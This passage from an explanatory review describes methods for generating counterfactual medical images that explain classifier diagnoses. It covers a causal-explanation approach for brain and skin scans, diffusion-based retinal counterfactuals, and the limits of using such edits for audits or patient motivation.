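*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, from September 2026, does without a generator and concentrates on negative diagnoses. It starts from a formal definition of why a classifier gave a label. Let $x_S$ be the picture with everything hidden except a set of pixels $S$, and $x_{\setminus S}$ the picture with only $S$ hidden. The set is a "complete" explanation if

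$$f(x_S) = f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x_{\setminus S}) \neq f(x),$$

and no smaller part of it meets both conditions. For a scan labelled "tumour", such a set may pick out the tumour. For a scan labelled "no tumour", it is much less informative, because hiding parts of a picture is a way to locate something, and here the classifier found nothing to locate.

For a negative scan, the program therefore asks what would have made it positive:

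1. It finds the most similar scan that the classifier labelled positive and retrieves the explanation computed for it.
2. It lists the pixel values in that explanation and places a small rectangle on the negative scan, at the explanation's centre or wherever a doctor chooses.
3. It moves the pixels inside the rectangle gradually towards the listed values, running the classifier after each step.
4. If the label doesn't change within a set distance from the original, it tries a larger rectangle. Once the label changes, it smooths the edges.

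The researchers tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions that the classifiers had labelled negative, correctly or not. Within fairly tight limits on how much a picture could change, the method flipped the labels of 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin pictures. Two generative methods did worse under those limits. When larger changes were allowed, they flipped more of the skin labels, but some of their pictures showed what looked like a different lesion. One of them also produced altered pictures that were much more alike than the originals, which suggests it had learned a single standard way to produce a positive label.

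In one example, the classifier missed a real tumour but labelled the image "tumour" after a small edit. A doctor can use such edits to test whether changing a particular region would have altered the diagnosis. But the program keeps only the pixel values from the other patient's explanation and discards their arrangement. It can make a region as bright as a tumour without giving it a tumour's shape, so an edited image that the classifier labels "tumour" may look nothing like disease.

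The researchers consider this an advantage for an audit, because a classifier that labels a meaningless bright patch as a tumour has a fault that should be found. But the patch may be so unlike a real scan that the fault never arises in practice. The explanations also come from hiding pixels, usually by setting them to zero, which badly distorted the output of the brain-scan classifier studied by Sridhar and colleagues. The researchers have not yet tested whether doctors find the pictures useful.

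### A healthier picture and a healthier patient

In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models*, ophthalmologists could hardly tell altered retinal images from real ones. This realism avoids the distraction of obvious flaws, but a specialist may not notice when an edit has added an unrequested sign of disease. In the dermatology audit, the dermatologists and most of the classifiers generally agreed on which version of an image looked more like melanoma, so the generators could evidently produce convincing signs of cancer.

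A smallest-change search should do that if the classifier relies on those signs, but doing so would ruin a what-if test of a drain or a ruler. One safeguard is to have specialists diagnose the original and edited pictures without knowing which is which, and to discard the edit if the diagnosis changes. Few people are qualified to do this. The user study in *Explaining in Style* covered faces, pets and leaves, but not retinas.

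Even a perfect edit to an image shows only how the classifier's answer would change. Removing a patient's eyeliner might lower the predicted probability of low haemoglobin, but it wouldn't change the patient's haemoglobin level. Generating an image of how a disease would have developed under different treatment requires a model of the disease, which a classifier trained to recognise it doesn't provide.

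The retinal study nevertheless proposes showing people with diabetic eye disease how their own retinas might look after good or poor blood-sugar control, to encourage them to follow treatment. If Google's blood-sugar classifier guided the pictures, they might misleadingly show good control as a thicker pale ring around the cornea, a link that arose from which patients had stayed in the screening programme.
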